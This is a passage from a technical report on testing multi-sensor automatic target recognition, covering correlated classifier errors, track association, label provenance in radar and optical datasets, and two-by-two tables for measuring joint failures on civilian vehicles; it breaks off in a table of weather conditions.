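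Leap's simulations only partly confirmed the calculated pattern. With 1,000 examples of each class, the network that combined probabilities did better at a correlation of 0.99 than at 0.84, but not better than at zero. *An Investigation of the Optimal Sensor Ensemble for Sensor Fusion* (Clemans, 2004) extended the experiments to three classifiers and noted that earlier researchers had been unable to find one consistent rule even for the simplest correlated case.

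The low sensitivity of the independence rules is also less reassuring than it looks, because Leap judged the methods mainly by their ROC curves, which depend only on how a system ranks objects from least to most suspicious. If a system counts every report twice, the ranking and the curve stay the same, but the system assigns a probability of 80% to an object that has a 17% chance of being a launcher. To detect this error, testers have to count how many of the objects assigned a probability near 80% were launchers.

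Leap called his use of fabricated data the biggest shortcoming of his research. In *Optimization of Automatic Target Recognition with a Reject Option*, Laine (2005) applied Boolean rules and neural networks to measured data at four levels of correlation. The data came from polarimetric radar, which distinguishes echoes by the orientation of their waves. Laine concluded that reducing the correlation within and across the sensors "may improve" recognition. This is better evidence than a simulation, but all the sensors were radars, so it can't show how often a radar and an infrared imager make the same errors.

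### Correlated features and coincident errors

These studies measured correlations between features, so an assessor can't use them in the joint failure formula, which takes the correlation between errors. Suppose two sensors each use one normally distributed feature with a threshold that 1% of civilian trucks exceed. If the two features have a correlation of 0.5 among civilian trucks, both sensors will misclassify the same truck in about 0.13% of cases. That is 13 times the rate under independence, but the correlation between the errors is only about 0.12. Using 0.5 in the formula would overstate the joint error rate by a factor of four.

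The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose the features are independent for ordinary trucks, but one civilian truck in 200 carries a folded crane that resembles a launch rail to both sensors and raises each feature by three standard deviations. Across all the trucks, the features' correlation is only about 0.04. Yet both sensors are wrong on the same truck about 0.29% of the time, more than twice as often as in the previous example, and nearly all of these trucks carry a crane.

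The correlation coefficient between features mainly describes typical data, but misidentifications come from extreme values. A supplier may truthfully report that the radar and infrared features are almost uncorrelated without having shown that the classifiers make different mistakes. Correlated features can even help when the correlation comes from shared noise that the fusion stage can remove. The assessor therefore needs to see which objects each classifier misidentified.

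### Separate classifications and learned fusion

Investigators can inspect the individual classifications in a system that keeps them separate, such as the one in *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification*. In *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities*, Stroscher and Schneider present a prototype for identifying aircraft, based on a draft of the NATO standard. The prototype combines local and remote information and gives the operator a recommendation with an explanation.

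With records of this kind, an investigator can see that radar favoured "launcher" by 20 to 1, infrared favoured "bus" by 5 to 1, and the system reported a launcher. The separate results also let testers measure how often both sensors are wrong, but recording them separately doesn't make the sensors independent.

Learned feature-level fusion can be more accurate because it uses details that are lost when each sensor's data is classified separately. Two weak clues, such as a faint radar outline and a warm patch in the right place, might each fall below their sensor's threshold but still be convincing together. *An investigation of the effects of correlation and autocorrelation on classifier fusion* (Leap, Clemans and colleagues, 2008) compared this approach with decision-level fusion and an intermediate method that combines probabilities. In Leap's earlier thesis, the network that used all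 the features matched or beat the other methods on nearly every problem. The main exception was a case with few examples and high autocorrelation.

As with all feature-level fusion, that network gave no separate result for each sensor. Investigators can switch off one sensor's input, such as infrared, and see how the output changes. This measures how much the network relies on that sensor, but not what an independently trained infrared classifier would have reported. As with the rule tuned to 0.99, the network may also have learned relationships between the sensors that hold only in its training data, and an opponent may be able to exploit them.

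Some designs fall between the two. A Bayesian network can represent the dependence between features explicitly, so that designers can inspect and correct it. Maurer, Schirmer and colleagues (2006), in *Sensor Fusion Architectures for Ballistic Missile Defense*, warn that treating strongly correlated features as independent may degrade performance. But a full network may take too long to compute during an engagement, so they investigated combining several small networks that run in parallel. Designers can also run a separate infrared classifier alongside the learned system and record its output for comparison. This requires more computing, and the classifier's errors may still coincide with those of the main system.

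Several of these systems can also leave an object unclassified. Laine included such a reject option, and Mindrup added one to Leap's experiments. The option removes doubtful cases near the threshold, but it will not remove a case in which a shared error has made the combined evidence look strong, because that case falls far from the threshold.

### Reports matched to the wrong vehicle

All these calculations assume that the reports describe the same object. The algorithm has to establish this first, usually by comparing positions, a step called association. Suppose a radar locates vehicles with a standard error of 20 metres and an infrared imager with a standard error of 10 metres. The difference between their reports on the same vehicle then has a standard error of about 22 metres. A system that accepts differences of up to three standard errors will match reports as far apart as 67 metres.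 In a column of vehicles spaced 25 metres apart, a radar report could then match any of five vehicles.

An association error can make the sensors appear to agree even if they are never wrong about the same object. Suppose the radar misclassifies a bus as a launcher, while the infrared imager correctly identifies a real launcher 50 metres away. If the system merges the two reports, it displays one launcher that both sensors have confirmed, and the weapon may aim at the bus. Because the infrared imager was correct, the joint failure formula does not count this case.

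Some systems might also use class labels to choose between possible matches. If the radar has misclassified a bus as a launcher and all five vehicles within range are harmless, an infrared classifier that mislabels 4% of such vehicles as launchers will mislabel at least one of the five about 18% of the time. A system that prefers the matching label will then find a false confirmation in about 18% of these cases instead of 4%. Agreement that helped to select the match can't also count as full evidence that the classification is right.

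Moving vehicles make association harder. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022) points out that the most informative evidence, such as imagery, is often sparse or late, and may be hard to match to a single track. Gaps in tracks and closely spaced objects add to the uncertainty. Peri describes the same difficulty with tracks that cross and with targets too close together for a sensor to separate.

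Suppose a system is 99% certain that one of two vehicles is a launcher and the other a bus. They pass under a bridge together, and there is a 20% chance that the system swaps their tracks. The probability that the "launcher" track still follows the launcher is then 79%. If an infrared report with a likelihood ratio of 20 indicates that this vehicle is the bus, the probability that it is the launcher should fall to 16%. A system that has kept its original 99% will still calculate 83%, so if the tracks were swapped, it will continue to identify the bus as the launcher despite the correct infrared report.

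One remedy is a multi-hypothesis tracker, which keeps several possible matches open until later evidence favours one of them. Peri's laboratory planned to add such a tracker to its simulation of two cruisers, an aircraft carrier and a surveillance aircraft, to better match emitter reports to radar tracks. The number of hypotheses grows quickly in dense traffic, so a practical system has to discard the less likely ones and may discard the right one.

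Double counting also makes matching worse. If a system calculates a position uncertainty of 10 metres when the true figure is 20, it may reject a correct report as too distant and create a second track for the same vehicle. Testers will miss such errors if they give each classifier separate, already matched images of single vehicles. They have to score the complete system on groups of vehicles whose positions they recorded independently, and check that both reports behind each confirmation came from the same vehicle.

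## Tracing training data and labels to their source

Two reports on the same vehicle can both be wrong because of what the classifiers learned, even if the fusion algorithm combines them correctly. A classifier learns from examples, each labeled with the class that someone recorded as correct. If a radar classifier and an infrared classifier learned from the same wrong labels, they will tend to agree on the wrong class, however different the sensors are.

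### Copying labels from one sensor to another

Most people can recognise a truck in an aerial photograph, but few can do so in a radar image. Zhou and colleagues note that labelling SAR images usually takes specialist knowledge. Annotators can still overlook or mislabel objects because of weak reflections, occlusion and similar-looking classes. Infrared images are easier to read, but they show few markings, and a truck looks different when its engine is warm than when it is cold.

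Dataset builders therefore often label images that are easier to read and copy the labels to the radar images. In *EuroSAT-SAR*, Wang, Hernández and colleagues took an existing set of labelled optical satellite images and matched each one with the radar image at the same coordinates, which gave them 27,000 radar images in ten classes.

In *M4-SAR*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) labelled 112,174 pairs of optical and radar satellite images in stages. They labelled 5% of the cloudless optical images by hand and trained a detector on them. The detector labelled another 5%, people corrected its output, and the researchers retrained it on the enlarged set, repeating the cycle until every optical image had labels. They then projected the labels onto the radar images. If the first annotators had mislabelled water tanks as oil tanks, the detector would probably have proposed the same wrong label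 in every later round, and the radar images would have received it too.

Copying labels works best for objects that don't move. The two images in a pair could be taken several days apart, so the researchers left out ships and kept six static classes, such as bridges and oil tanks. Even static objects can be hard to align on uneven ground, where *SOMA-1M* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that radar and optical images remain significantly misaligned after standard geographic correction. Vehicles are small and mobile, so a copied label can easily be attached to the wrong vehicle unless both sensors record at the same moment.

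Self-driving car researchers have automated the labelling as well as the copying. *Training Object Detectors With Noisy Data* (2019) describes a dataset of camera and radar recordings that an existing image detector labelled. If that detector mistook a trailer for a van, a radar classifier trained on the recordings could learn the same mistake.

### UNICORN and the MAVIC-C challenge

UNICORN, a public dataset from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, is closer to military ATR. In 2008, an aircraft carrying a six-camera optical system and a SAR recorded the same streets in Dayton, Ohio, with both sensors. The dataset contains a small optical image and a small radar image of each vehicle. An annual competition, now called MAVIC-C, uses these pairs to compare classifiers.

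*Multi-modal Aerial View Object Classification Challenge Results* (Low, Nina and colleagues, 2023) and the report on the next round, *Multi-modal Aerial View Image Challenge* (Low, Nina and colleagues, 2024), both describe the classes as labelled by hand. Each pair of images has one label, which counts as correct for both sensors. Neither description specifies whether the annotators looked at the optical image, the radar image or both. They probably relied on the optical image, because it shows the vehicle much more clearly.

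In the 2023 competition, the best team using both optical and radar images reached 89.6% accuracy, and the best using radar alone reached 63.2%. Most of that gap probably reflects how much more an optical image shows. But if the annotators worked from the optical images, a classifier that receives the same images can also reproduce their mistakes, and the test would count those as correct answers.

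The class list has also changed. *NTIRE 2021 Multi-modal Aerial View Object Classification Challenge* (2021) lists 633 training pairs for flatbed trucks with trailers in the first round, and the 2023 round had 714 for the same class. In 2024, a class for semi trucks with trailers replaced it, and flatbed trucks with trailers moved to a list of rarer objects outside the ten classes. The 2024 dataset description doesn't explain the change. Someone may have re-examined the vehicles and corrected their labels, which would be good practice, but an assessor would need a record of who corrected them and from which image.

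### Ship labels from radio broadcasts

Radar images of ships have a source of labels that images of land vehicles lack. Many ships broadcast their identity, position, type and size by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). FUSAR-Ship is a dataset of images from the Chinese radar satellite Gaofen-3. An automatic procedure matched ships in the images to AIS messages, producing more than 5,000 ship images with AIS information. Fudan University's *FUSAR-Ship Dataset version 1.0* lists each ship's identity number, length and width from AIS, along with a type such as bulk carrier.

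*SAR Ship Target Recognition via Selective Feature Discrimination and Multifeature Center Classifier* (2023) calls the labels in a similar dataset, OpenSARShip, reliable because they come from AIS. However, *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls label noise in ship datasets "a significant challenge". This caution is justified, because an AIS broadcast contains whatever someone entered, and the software may match it to the wrong ship. *xView3-SAR* (2022) notes that AIS messages and radar images have different timestamps and that one message may fit several vessels. A ship moving at 10 metres per second travels 600 metres in a minute, which in a busy harbour can put it where another ship was.

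Shaya's *SAR Ship Gulf* (2026) contains 18,342 radar images labelled automatically from AIS, with no manual annotation. The images show only 2,088 ships, so each ship appears about nine times on average. The labelling software weighs four signals, which may catch some wrong entries, but a wrong entry that it accepts can recur in every image of that ship. If a tester splits the images at random, the same ship with the same wrong label will probably appear in both the training and test sets.

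AIS can also supply labels for other sensors. *Logic Rules Meet Deep Learning* (2021) describes ship photographs labelled from the AIS type field. If several ships of one kind broadcast the wrong type, a camera classifier trained on such photographs and a radar classifier trained on AIS-matched images could both learn the error. A signals sensor that receives AIS would report the same wrong type, so all three sensors would agree because of the same kind of faulty AIS entry.

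*Ship Detection in SAR Images with Human-in-the-Loop* (2024) attributes most of its unmatched ships to gaps in AIS coverage and to ships that were not transmitting. This method can't assign a type label to a ship without an AIS match, so classifiers learn mainly from ships that transmit, although a naval operator may care most about those that don't.

### Random and systematic label errors

*Probabilistic Machine Learning for Noisy Labels in Earth Observation* (2025) lists sources of wrong labels, including non-expert annotators, disagreement between experts and misaligned annotations. For fused sensors, it matters most whether the errors are random or follow a pattern.

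Suppose there are two labels, "launcher" and "other", and annotators choose the wrong one with probability q, whatever the vehicle looks like. Let s be the true share of launchers among vehicles of a given appearance. The share that carries the label "launcher" is then:

s(1 − q) + (1 − s)q = q + (1 − 2q)s

If q is 10%, a group of vehicles that is 90% launchers will have 82% labelled as launchers, and a group that is 10% launchers will have 18%. Each group stays on the same side of 50%, so with enough examples, a classifier that picks the likelier label makes the same choices as it would with perfect labels. It needs more examples to do so, and its confidence is lower.

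A rare class may not have enough examples to offset labelling errors. The 2024 version of UNICORN has 353 training pairs of semi trucks with trailers, so a 10% error rate would leave about 35 misleading pairs, which a large network might memorise. This would weaken both classifiers, but it would not teach them a consistent rule about another kind of vehicle.

Systematic labelling errors can teach a classifier a false rule. If annotators label every crane truck a launcher, the classifier learns to do the same, and further examples with the same error only increase its confidence in the wrong label. In a neighbouring field, *Align and Segment* (2026), which studies building outlines on satellite images, reports that systematic errors account for most label misalignment in geospatial work. That finding concerns the position of labels, so the balance between systematic and random errors may differ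 for class labels.

### A crane truck labelled as a launcher

The previous section described a civilian truck whose folded crane resembled a launch rail in both radar and infrared. Wrong labels can lead to the same mistake even if the truck doesn't resemble a launcher in either. For example, an annotator looking at optical images might mistake the crane for a launch rail and label all such trucks as launchers. The dataset's makers might then copy that label to the radar and infrared images.

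Crane trucks make up 0.5% of objects, or 50 in every 10,000. Both classifiers have learned the wrong label, "launcher", and report it for the same 90% of crane trucks, so both misidentify the same 45. If each classifier instead reported "launcher" for an independent random 90%, both would still misidentify about 41 of the same trucks.

Suppose each classifier also misidentifies 55 other objects, for a total error rate of 1%. If the errors were independent, both classifiers would be wrong about only one of the 10,000 objects. Instead, both are wrong about 45, which corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.45. An AND rule passes all 45 crane trucks as launchers. If the area also contains 50 real launchers and both sensors recognise 45 of them, half of the 90 objects confirmed as launchers are crane trucks.

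Better sensors would not solve this. Even if a radar image perfectly showed the difference between a crane and a launch rail, the classifier would use that difference to recognise crane trucks and report them as launchers.

A test set labelled in the same way hides the fault. It scores all 45 misidentifications as correct, and it counts the five crane trucks that the classifiers got right as missed launchers. Suppose a developer then trains a corrected classifier, which gets all 50 crane trucks right and still makes the other 55 errors:

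| Classifier | True errors per 10,000 objects | Errors the test counts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the wrong label | 100 | 60 |
| Corrected for crane trucks | 55 | 105 |

A developer who chooses between the two by test score will discard the better one.

Random errors in test labels have the opposite effect. If 0.5% of 10,000 test labels are wrong at random and both sensors identify those objects correctly, the test records 50 false joint failures. A tester who finds many joint failures should re-examine the labels before attributing the failures to the sensors.

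### Class lists, vehicles and places

Classifiers can also share errors when every label is correct but the dataset is narrow. A classifier usually has to choose from a fixed list of classes. If the list contains launchers and tanks but no crane trucks, every sensor's classifier has to mislabel a crane truck, and "launcher" may be the closest match for all of them.

Liu and colleagues report that over half of SAR ATR studies still use MSTAR, an American dataset from the 1990s with ten types of vehicle. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025), which uses MSTAR to test a method for learning from noisy labels, describes all ten as military. Such a test can show whether a classifier confuses one military vehicle with another, but not whether it would mistake a bus for a military vehicle. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment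 (SAMPLE) Dataset* adds simulated radar images to part of MSTAR, but these are based on computer models of MSTAR vehicles, so they add no new types of vehicle.

Most of MSTAR's public images also come from one location, and Liu and colleagues warn that the background is correlated with the class. Data from two sensors that record the same trial could have the same problem. If every launcher stood on grass and every truck on tarmac, both classifiers might learn to associate grass with launchers, and both could then mistake a farm truck in a field for a launcher.

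Familiar places may have raised accuracy considerably in MAVIC-C. In 2023, one team found many repeated scenes in the data. It grouped similar test images and gave each group the label most of its images had received. For 2024, the organisers separated the training and test images by geographic region, and the best radar accuracy fell from 63.2% to 38.9%. The class list and the teams had also changed, so the new places may not account for the whole drop.

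The organisers also add unfamiliar objects, such as dump trucks and planes, to see whether classifiers assign them low confidence. In 2024, four of the top ten teams separated these objects from the known classes perfectly but identified the ten known classes about as well as guessing. The winning team identified 37.9% of the known vehicles and separated unfamiliar objects well but imperfectly. An assessor should therefore ask how well the same classifier both identifies known classes and separates unfamiliar objects.

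Research on ships has a similar weakness. According to *A Survey on SAR ship classification using Deep Learning* (2025), two public datasets, FUSAR-Ship and OpenSARShip, are the main ones in the literature. Researchers often use only some of the classes in a dataset, so classifiers trained on them have no label for the remaining ships. *Energy Score-based Pseudo-Label Filtering and Adaptive Loss* (2024) keeps five classes from FUSAR-Ship, and *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* (2026) keeps three, to match the classes in another dataset.

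Broader datasets can be built, but they take a long time to collect. Liu and colleagues spent nearly two years collecting 194,324 radar images of 40 vehicle types in five kinds of scene. Methods that had done well on earlier datasets performed worse when the scene or viewing angle changed.

### Optical foundation models used for SAR

Labelled radar images are scarce, so engineers commonly start from a network trained on ordinary photographs. A camera classifier and a radar classifier may then share a starting network as well as labels. Hirsch, Hopgood and colleagues (2026) went further in *Cross-modal learning for SAR target recognition using optical vision foundation models*, using optical images to guide the training of a radar classifier.

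They used UNICORN's ten vehicle classes and DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model that Meta trained on 1.7 billion images. One copy of DINOv3, which they left unchanged, converted each optical image into a list of 384 numbers. The researchers averaged these lists within each class to make a prototype, a single reference point for "bus" or "van". They then adapted a second copy to radar images by training a small set of added parameters. The training minimised a weighted sum:

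Loss = 0.4 × classification error + 0.6 × (1 − cosine of the angle to the optical prototype)

The second term pulls each radar image's list of numbers towards the optical prototype of its class. Once trained, the classifier needs only radar images. The table compares its accuracy on 770 test images, averaged over five training runs, with that of the alternatives. Guessing would score 10%.

| Method | Accuracy |
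|---|---|
| DINOv3 unchanged, with a simple classifier added | 26.9% |
| Adapted with radar images only | 29.8% |
| Adapted with artificial prototypes | 29.3% |
| Adapted to match the overall spread of optical features | 31.8% |
| Adapted with optical prototypes | 33.3% |

Training with optical prototypes raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points over radar-only training, or about 27 of the 770 images. The artificial prototypes, which were evenly spaced points with no optical information, gave no improvement over radar images alone. This suggests that the gain came from the content of the optical images and not merely from pushing the classes apart. When the researchers counted sedans, SUVs, vans and pickup trucks as one class, accuracy rose from 41.1% with the unchanged model to 52.2% with optical prototypes.

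The improvement over the unchanged model was uneven. Accuracy on box trucks rose from 25.8% to 61.5%, but accuracy on sedans fell from 41.6% to 19.2%. Hirsch and colleagues suggest that the unchanged model had predicted sedans too often because they dominate the training data, and that the prototypes shifted some of those predictions to similar vehicles. The radar classifier may also have inherited a weakness from the optical features, which barely separate sedans from pickup trucks. The prototypes for the two classes were only 6.5 degrees apart. Radar images of the two are also alike, and the accuracy figures for each class can't show which explanation is right.

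The study did not measure whether the radar classifier makes the same errors as an optical one. To find out, researchers could run an optical classifier on the matching optical images and count how often both classifiers are wrong, with and without the prototypes. They would also need a radar classifier with no optical training, because every method in the comparison started from DINOv3.

Extra accuracy helps a system that uses radar alone, but it could harm a system that treats agreement between camera and radar as confirmation if it also makes their errors more correlated. Suppose optical guidance cuts a radar classifier's error rate by a tenth, from 2% to 1.8%, but raises its error correlation with a camera classifier from 0.05 to 0.1. If the camera classifier errs 1% of the time, the joint failure formula, extended to unequal error rates, gives a rise in joint errors from 0.09% to 0.15%,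 or about two thirds. These correlations are invented, and nobody can tell from the study whether the real change is larger, smaller or zero.

The method could limit shared errors because it uses class averages instead of matched pairs. This lets developers take the optical images from an archive with different vehicles, places and annotators. Hirsch and colleagues acknowledge that separating the sources this way would be a stronger test of their method.

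### Checking where the labels came from

An assessor can start with the labelling records. For every label, a supplier should be able to state who or what assigned it, from which sensor's image, under which instructions, and whether anyone changed it later. *xView3-SAR* is a useful partial model because it gives the kind of source and a confidence level for each label. Of its 243,018 labels for objects at sea, 39.1% have both an automated and a human source, 33.4% only a human one and 27.5% only an automated one. An assessor can therefore begin with the labels that depend on one kind of source, which are about 61% of the total.

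Using separate labelling teams can keep a mistake in one sensor's labels out of the other's. Suppose a second team labels the radar images without seeing the optical ones and gets the crane trucks right, so the radar classifier misidentifies only 1% of them. The 45 joint misidentifications then fall to fewer than one. The radar team will make more random errors because its images are harder to read, but disagreements between the teams will show which objects to re-examine. The teams also need separate instructions, since two teams with the same faulty recognition guide may both label the crane truck a launcher.

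Physical verification provides evidence that doesn't depend on reading an image. *Wide angle SAR data for target discrimination research* describes a radar collection with vehicles of known make and model in three parking lots, plus seven "confuser" vehicles. *A challenge problem for SAR based GMTI in urban environments* describes another whose vehicle of interest was an instrumented Dodge Durango. In both cases, the researchers knew what the vehicle was before the radar recorded it. Verification is much harder to add later because researchers can't go back and inspect passing traffic, such as a truck that drove through Dayton in 2008.

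The number of labels a tester needs to check also depends on how the sample is chosen. In the crane truck case, a tester who picks objects at random would need to check about 600 to have a 95% chance of finding one mislabelled truck. If the tester checks only objects labelled "launcher", and half of those are crane trucks, five checks give a 97% chance. This sample would miss launchers mislabelled as civilian trucks, so the tester also needs to sample objects labelled as civilian trucks.

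Developers can also train each sensor's classifier on data from different vehicles, places and annotators, which should lower the correlation between the classifiers' errors, though perhaps not to zero. This is harder for feature-level fusion, which is usually trained on matched recordings. Either way, the test set needs matched recordings of physically verified vehicles, including the civilian types common where the weapon will operate. Developers must keep those recordings out of training.

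## Measuring whether the sensors fail together

Testers can use matched recordings of verified vehicles to count how often two sensors are wrong about the same vehicle. Published trials of fused target recognition seldom include that count. They usually report the accuracy of each sensor alone and of the fused system, and present the difference as the benefit of fusion.

### What fusion trials report

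Kim and colleagues reported fuller results than most in their 2018 study of simulated radar and infrared images. Ten of their 16 vehicles were military and six were civilian, including a bus and a fire engine. They simulated each vehicle at 72 headings and four viewing heights, for a total of 4,608 images per sensor, and trained a separate neural network on each sensor's images. For the tests, they added noise to the images, blurred them, or slightly rotated or shifted them. The table shows how often each method chose the correct vehicle from the 16.

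| Method | Noise | Blur | Rotation | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar alone | 57.8% | 51.4% | 67.1% | 61.3% |
| Infrared alone | 75.2% | 69.1% | 73.4% | 75.0% |
| Bayesian fusion, assuming independence | 81.9% | 78.7% | 84.1% | 83.8% |
| Weighted sum of the two sensors' probabilities | 88.9% | 89.5% | 91.1% | 91.4% |
| Neural network given the weighted probabilities | 97.8% | 93.4% | 97.8% | 98.3% |

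Fusion helped in every test. However, the test images were altered copies of the training images, so each network had already trained on every vehicle from nearly the same angle. The random noise was separate for each sensor, so that source of error was independent by design. None of the four alterations resembles a wall that hides half the vehicle from both sensors.

Some published gains are predictions. Kahler and Blasch, in *Predicted Radar/Optical Feature Fusion Gains For Target Identification*, assumed that a camera identifies 70% of stationary vehicles correctly, an infrared imager 60% and a SAR 70%. Their model predicted 93% for the three together, a gain of 33% over the best single sensor. That figure assumes ideally chosen features and perfect alignment between the sensors' data. The model multiplies its result by an alignment score, so a score of 0.75 instead of 1 would bring the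 prediction back to 70%.

The model was checked against three published results. For a camera with an infrared imager, it predicted 92% and the published figure was 91%. For infrared with SAR, it predicted 83% and the published figure was 78%. The largest gap was for several infrared algorithms, where it predicted 95% and the published figure was 81%. Those algorithms fused decisions, whereas the model describes feature-level fusion.

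None of the model's inputs measures how often the sensors err on the same vehicle. Kahler and Blasch plotted each sensor's success rate against image quality and took the differences between the curves as a sign that the sensors' features are independent. But each curve shows one sensor's average success rate, and sensors with very different averages can still fail on the same vehicles.

The gain from fusion also depends on how closely the test conditions match the training conditions. In *Multi-platform EO and SAR fusion for target ID*, Ashby and Zelnio (2022) trained classifiers on camera and SAR images and fused the two sensors at both the decision and the feature level. When the conditions matched, many of the fusion methods did significantly better than a single sensor with sharper images. As the conditions diverged, only the most robust methods kept a significant advantage. The best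 of these, a feature-level method adapted from Sandia National Laboratories, also tolerated differences in viewing angle, so it could suit sensors on separate aircraft.

Real matched images are scarce, so researchers often pair real images with artificial ones. *Assessment of Various Multimodal Fusion Approaches* (2023) compares fusion methods on ten types of military vehicle, using measured radar images and computer-generated camera images. The networks were trained on views from 14 or 15 degrees above the ground and tested on views from 17 degrees. The researchers repeated each experiment 50 times because results vary even when the same network is trained on the same data. The error correlation between two sensors may also vary between training runs, so testers should measure it on the trained version that will enter service. They can't measure this correlation on these images, because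 a generated camera image doesn't contain the haze or foliage that was present when the radar recorded the real vehicle.

*Verification of a Decision Level Fusion Algorithm Using a Proven ATR System* (Thompson, 2006) compared simulated fusion results with results measured from more than 14,000 radar images, using an ATR system already in use on surveillance aircraft. The fusion algorithm combined up to four looks at the same vehicle. In the simulation, four looks raised the probability of correct identification above 95%, but the simulation overestimated the measured results by nearly 10% across all targets. With measured data, the probability of recognising that a vehicle was outside the system's library rose from 5% after one look to 55% after four, so the system would still often give an unfamiliar vehicle a familiar label.

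Thompson attributed most of the gap to the simulated ATR system, which drew its errors from average rates for broad ranges of viewing angle. For a BTR-70 troop carrier seen within 30 degrees of its front or rear, for example, the rate was 85% correct. If the real system were right 95% of the time over three quarters of that range and 55% of the time over the rest, two looks from nearly the same angle would both fail about 5% of the time, more than twice the rate that the average predicts. All the looks came from radar, so the study can't show how often radar and infrared errors coincide. But a simulation that draws each sensor's errors from its own average would also leave out the cases that are hard for both.

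Blasch, Vakil and colleagues, in *Multimodal Data Fusion Using Canonical Variates Analysis Confusion Matrix Fusion*, used ESCAPE, a field collection in which cameras, infrared imagers and radio receivers on two drones and a tower recorded the same moving vehicles. A radar also observed the vehicles, and lost track of a van that drove into a building. Recordings like these could show how often sensors fail together on real vehicles. But one run had only four vehicles, so even thousands of frames may contain few independent encounters.

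### Fused accuracy and joint errors

A rise in accuracy after fusion is good evidence that the second sensor adds information, but poor evidence that the sensors' errors are independent. In a rotation test from the simulated radar and infrared study, for example, radar correctly identified a military vehicle labelled TMM 36.1% of the time and infrared 11.1% of the time. Even if the two sensors were never right together, both were wrong in at least 52.8% of cases. Yet the fusion network identified the vehicle correctly 92.0% of the time.

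The network could do this because it received each sensor's probabilities for all 16 vehicles. If radar tends to confuse a TMM with one vehicle and infrared with another, the network can learn that this pair of mistakes indicates a TMM. This improves recognition but isn't confirmation, because neither sensor's own classifier identified the vehicle. It works only while the sensors keep making the mistakes they made in training.

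Fusion can also raise accuracy when joint errors are far more common than they would be if the sensors failed independently. Suppose a camera is right 98% of the time and an infrared imager 97%, and an ideal fusion rule always picks the correct answer when only one of them is right. If the errors are independent, the fused system is right 99.94% of the time. If joint errors are ten times as common, it is still right 99.4% of the time. Both figures exceed the better sensor's 98%, and either could be reported as "over 99%".

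### The two-by-two table

To measure dependence directly, testers sort every encounter by whether each sensor was right or wrong. Suppose the same camera and infrared imager each observe 10,000 civilian vehicles, and an error means reporting a launcher:

| | Infrared wrong | Infrared right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera wrong | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Camera right | 240 | 9,560 | 9,800 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

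If the errors were independent, both sensors would be wrong about 200 × 300 / 10,000 = 6 vehicles. They are wrong together about 60, ten times as many. The joint failure formula, adapted to unequal error rates, gives the error correlation:

r = (0.006 − 0.02 × 0.03) / √(0.02 × 0.98 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 0.23

Although the correlation is only 0.23, the table shows that the infrared imager misidentifies 30% of the vehicles that the camera gets wrong, compared with 2.4% of those that the camera gets right. The correlation also can't reach 1 when the sensors' error rates differ. Even if the infrared imager repeated every camera error, the correlation would be only 0.81.

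The second sensor is still useful. Under an AND rule, the pair misidentifies 0.6% of civilian vehicles, compared with 2% for the camera alone. This reduces the error rate by a factor of about 3, compared with 33 if the sensors' errors were independent. The count of 60 joint errors is also subject to chance. If the encounters are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46 to 77, so joint errors are roughly 8 to 13 times as common as they would be if the sensors failed independently.

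If a supplier publishes only each sensor's total, an assessor sees the 200 errors and the 300 errors, but the number of joint errors could be anywhere from 0 to 200. The assessor therefore needs each sensor's result for each encounter, and confidence that the test labels are correct.

Testers need a second table for real launchers, in which an error means a miss. If the classifiers choose among several classes, testers should also count the joint errors in which the classifiers chose the same wrong class, because only then do they appear to confirm each other. To fill in the table for a feature-level system, testers first have to train a separate classifier for each sensor.

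### Measurements from toy sensors and cars

The 2021 experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues used small networks and public sets of simple images, with no real sensors. In the handwriting experiment, training the networks on separate data lowered the correlation between their errors from about 0.71 to 0.58, but giving them different designs or different random starting values made almost no difference.

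Five networks received different views of the same three-dimensional digit, and the average correlation between pairs was about 0.25. A majority of the five identified 82% of the digits correctly, compared with the 90% expected if the networks were independent.

They also tried penalizing the networks during training for making the same mistakes. With the heaviest penalty, the average correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.15, but the share of digits that at least one network classified correctly also fell, from 97% to 88%. Some of the networks had become much worse. A supplier who reports a lower error correlation should therefore also show that the number of joint errors has fallen.

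Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, used data from real sensors on cars. They ran one detector on camera images and another on lidar data from the same scenes, then recorded whether each detector found each of 187,544 labelled objects. The miss rates in the table are derived from their published percentages, and the last two columns are calculated from those rates.

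| Objects | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both missed | Both, if independent | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |
| Within 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10 to 30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30 to 50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Beyond 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| Trucks | 50.6% | 29.3% | 26.4% | 14.8% | 0.51 |
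| Pedestrians | 57.9% | 50.8% | 37.1% | 29.4% | 0.31 |

The overall correlation is 0.40, but it rises from 0.16 for nearby objects to 0.51 for distant ones. The ratio of actual joint misses to the number expected if the sensors failed independently falls from 1.8 within 10 metres to 1.2 beyond 50, because at long range each sensor misses so many objects that joint misses can't exceed the expected number by much. A supplier could make the sensors look more or less independent by choosing which measure to quote, so an assessor should ask for all four counts in the two-by-two table.

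These figures are limited as evidence about weapons. They cover only misses, not how often both sensors mistake one kind of vehicle for another. The researchers counted an object as missed if a detector placed it too far from its labelled position, and they note that the results depend on the pair of detectors. Lidar uses light, as a camera does, so a camera and a radar might share fewer errors. Both detectors also miss far more objects than a fielded weapon's sensors should, and a correlation measured at such high error rates may not hold at low ones. Even so, the errors of two real sensors were clearly dependent in every range band.

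### Weather, range, class and cueing

A single table for a whole trial can describe conditions that no weapon will meet. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 civilian vehicles in the earlier example were in fog:

| Weather | Encounters | Camera wrong | Infrared wrong | Both wrong | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 9,000 | 90 | 135 | 2 | 1.4 |
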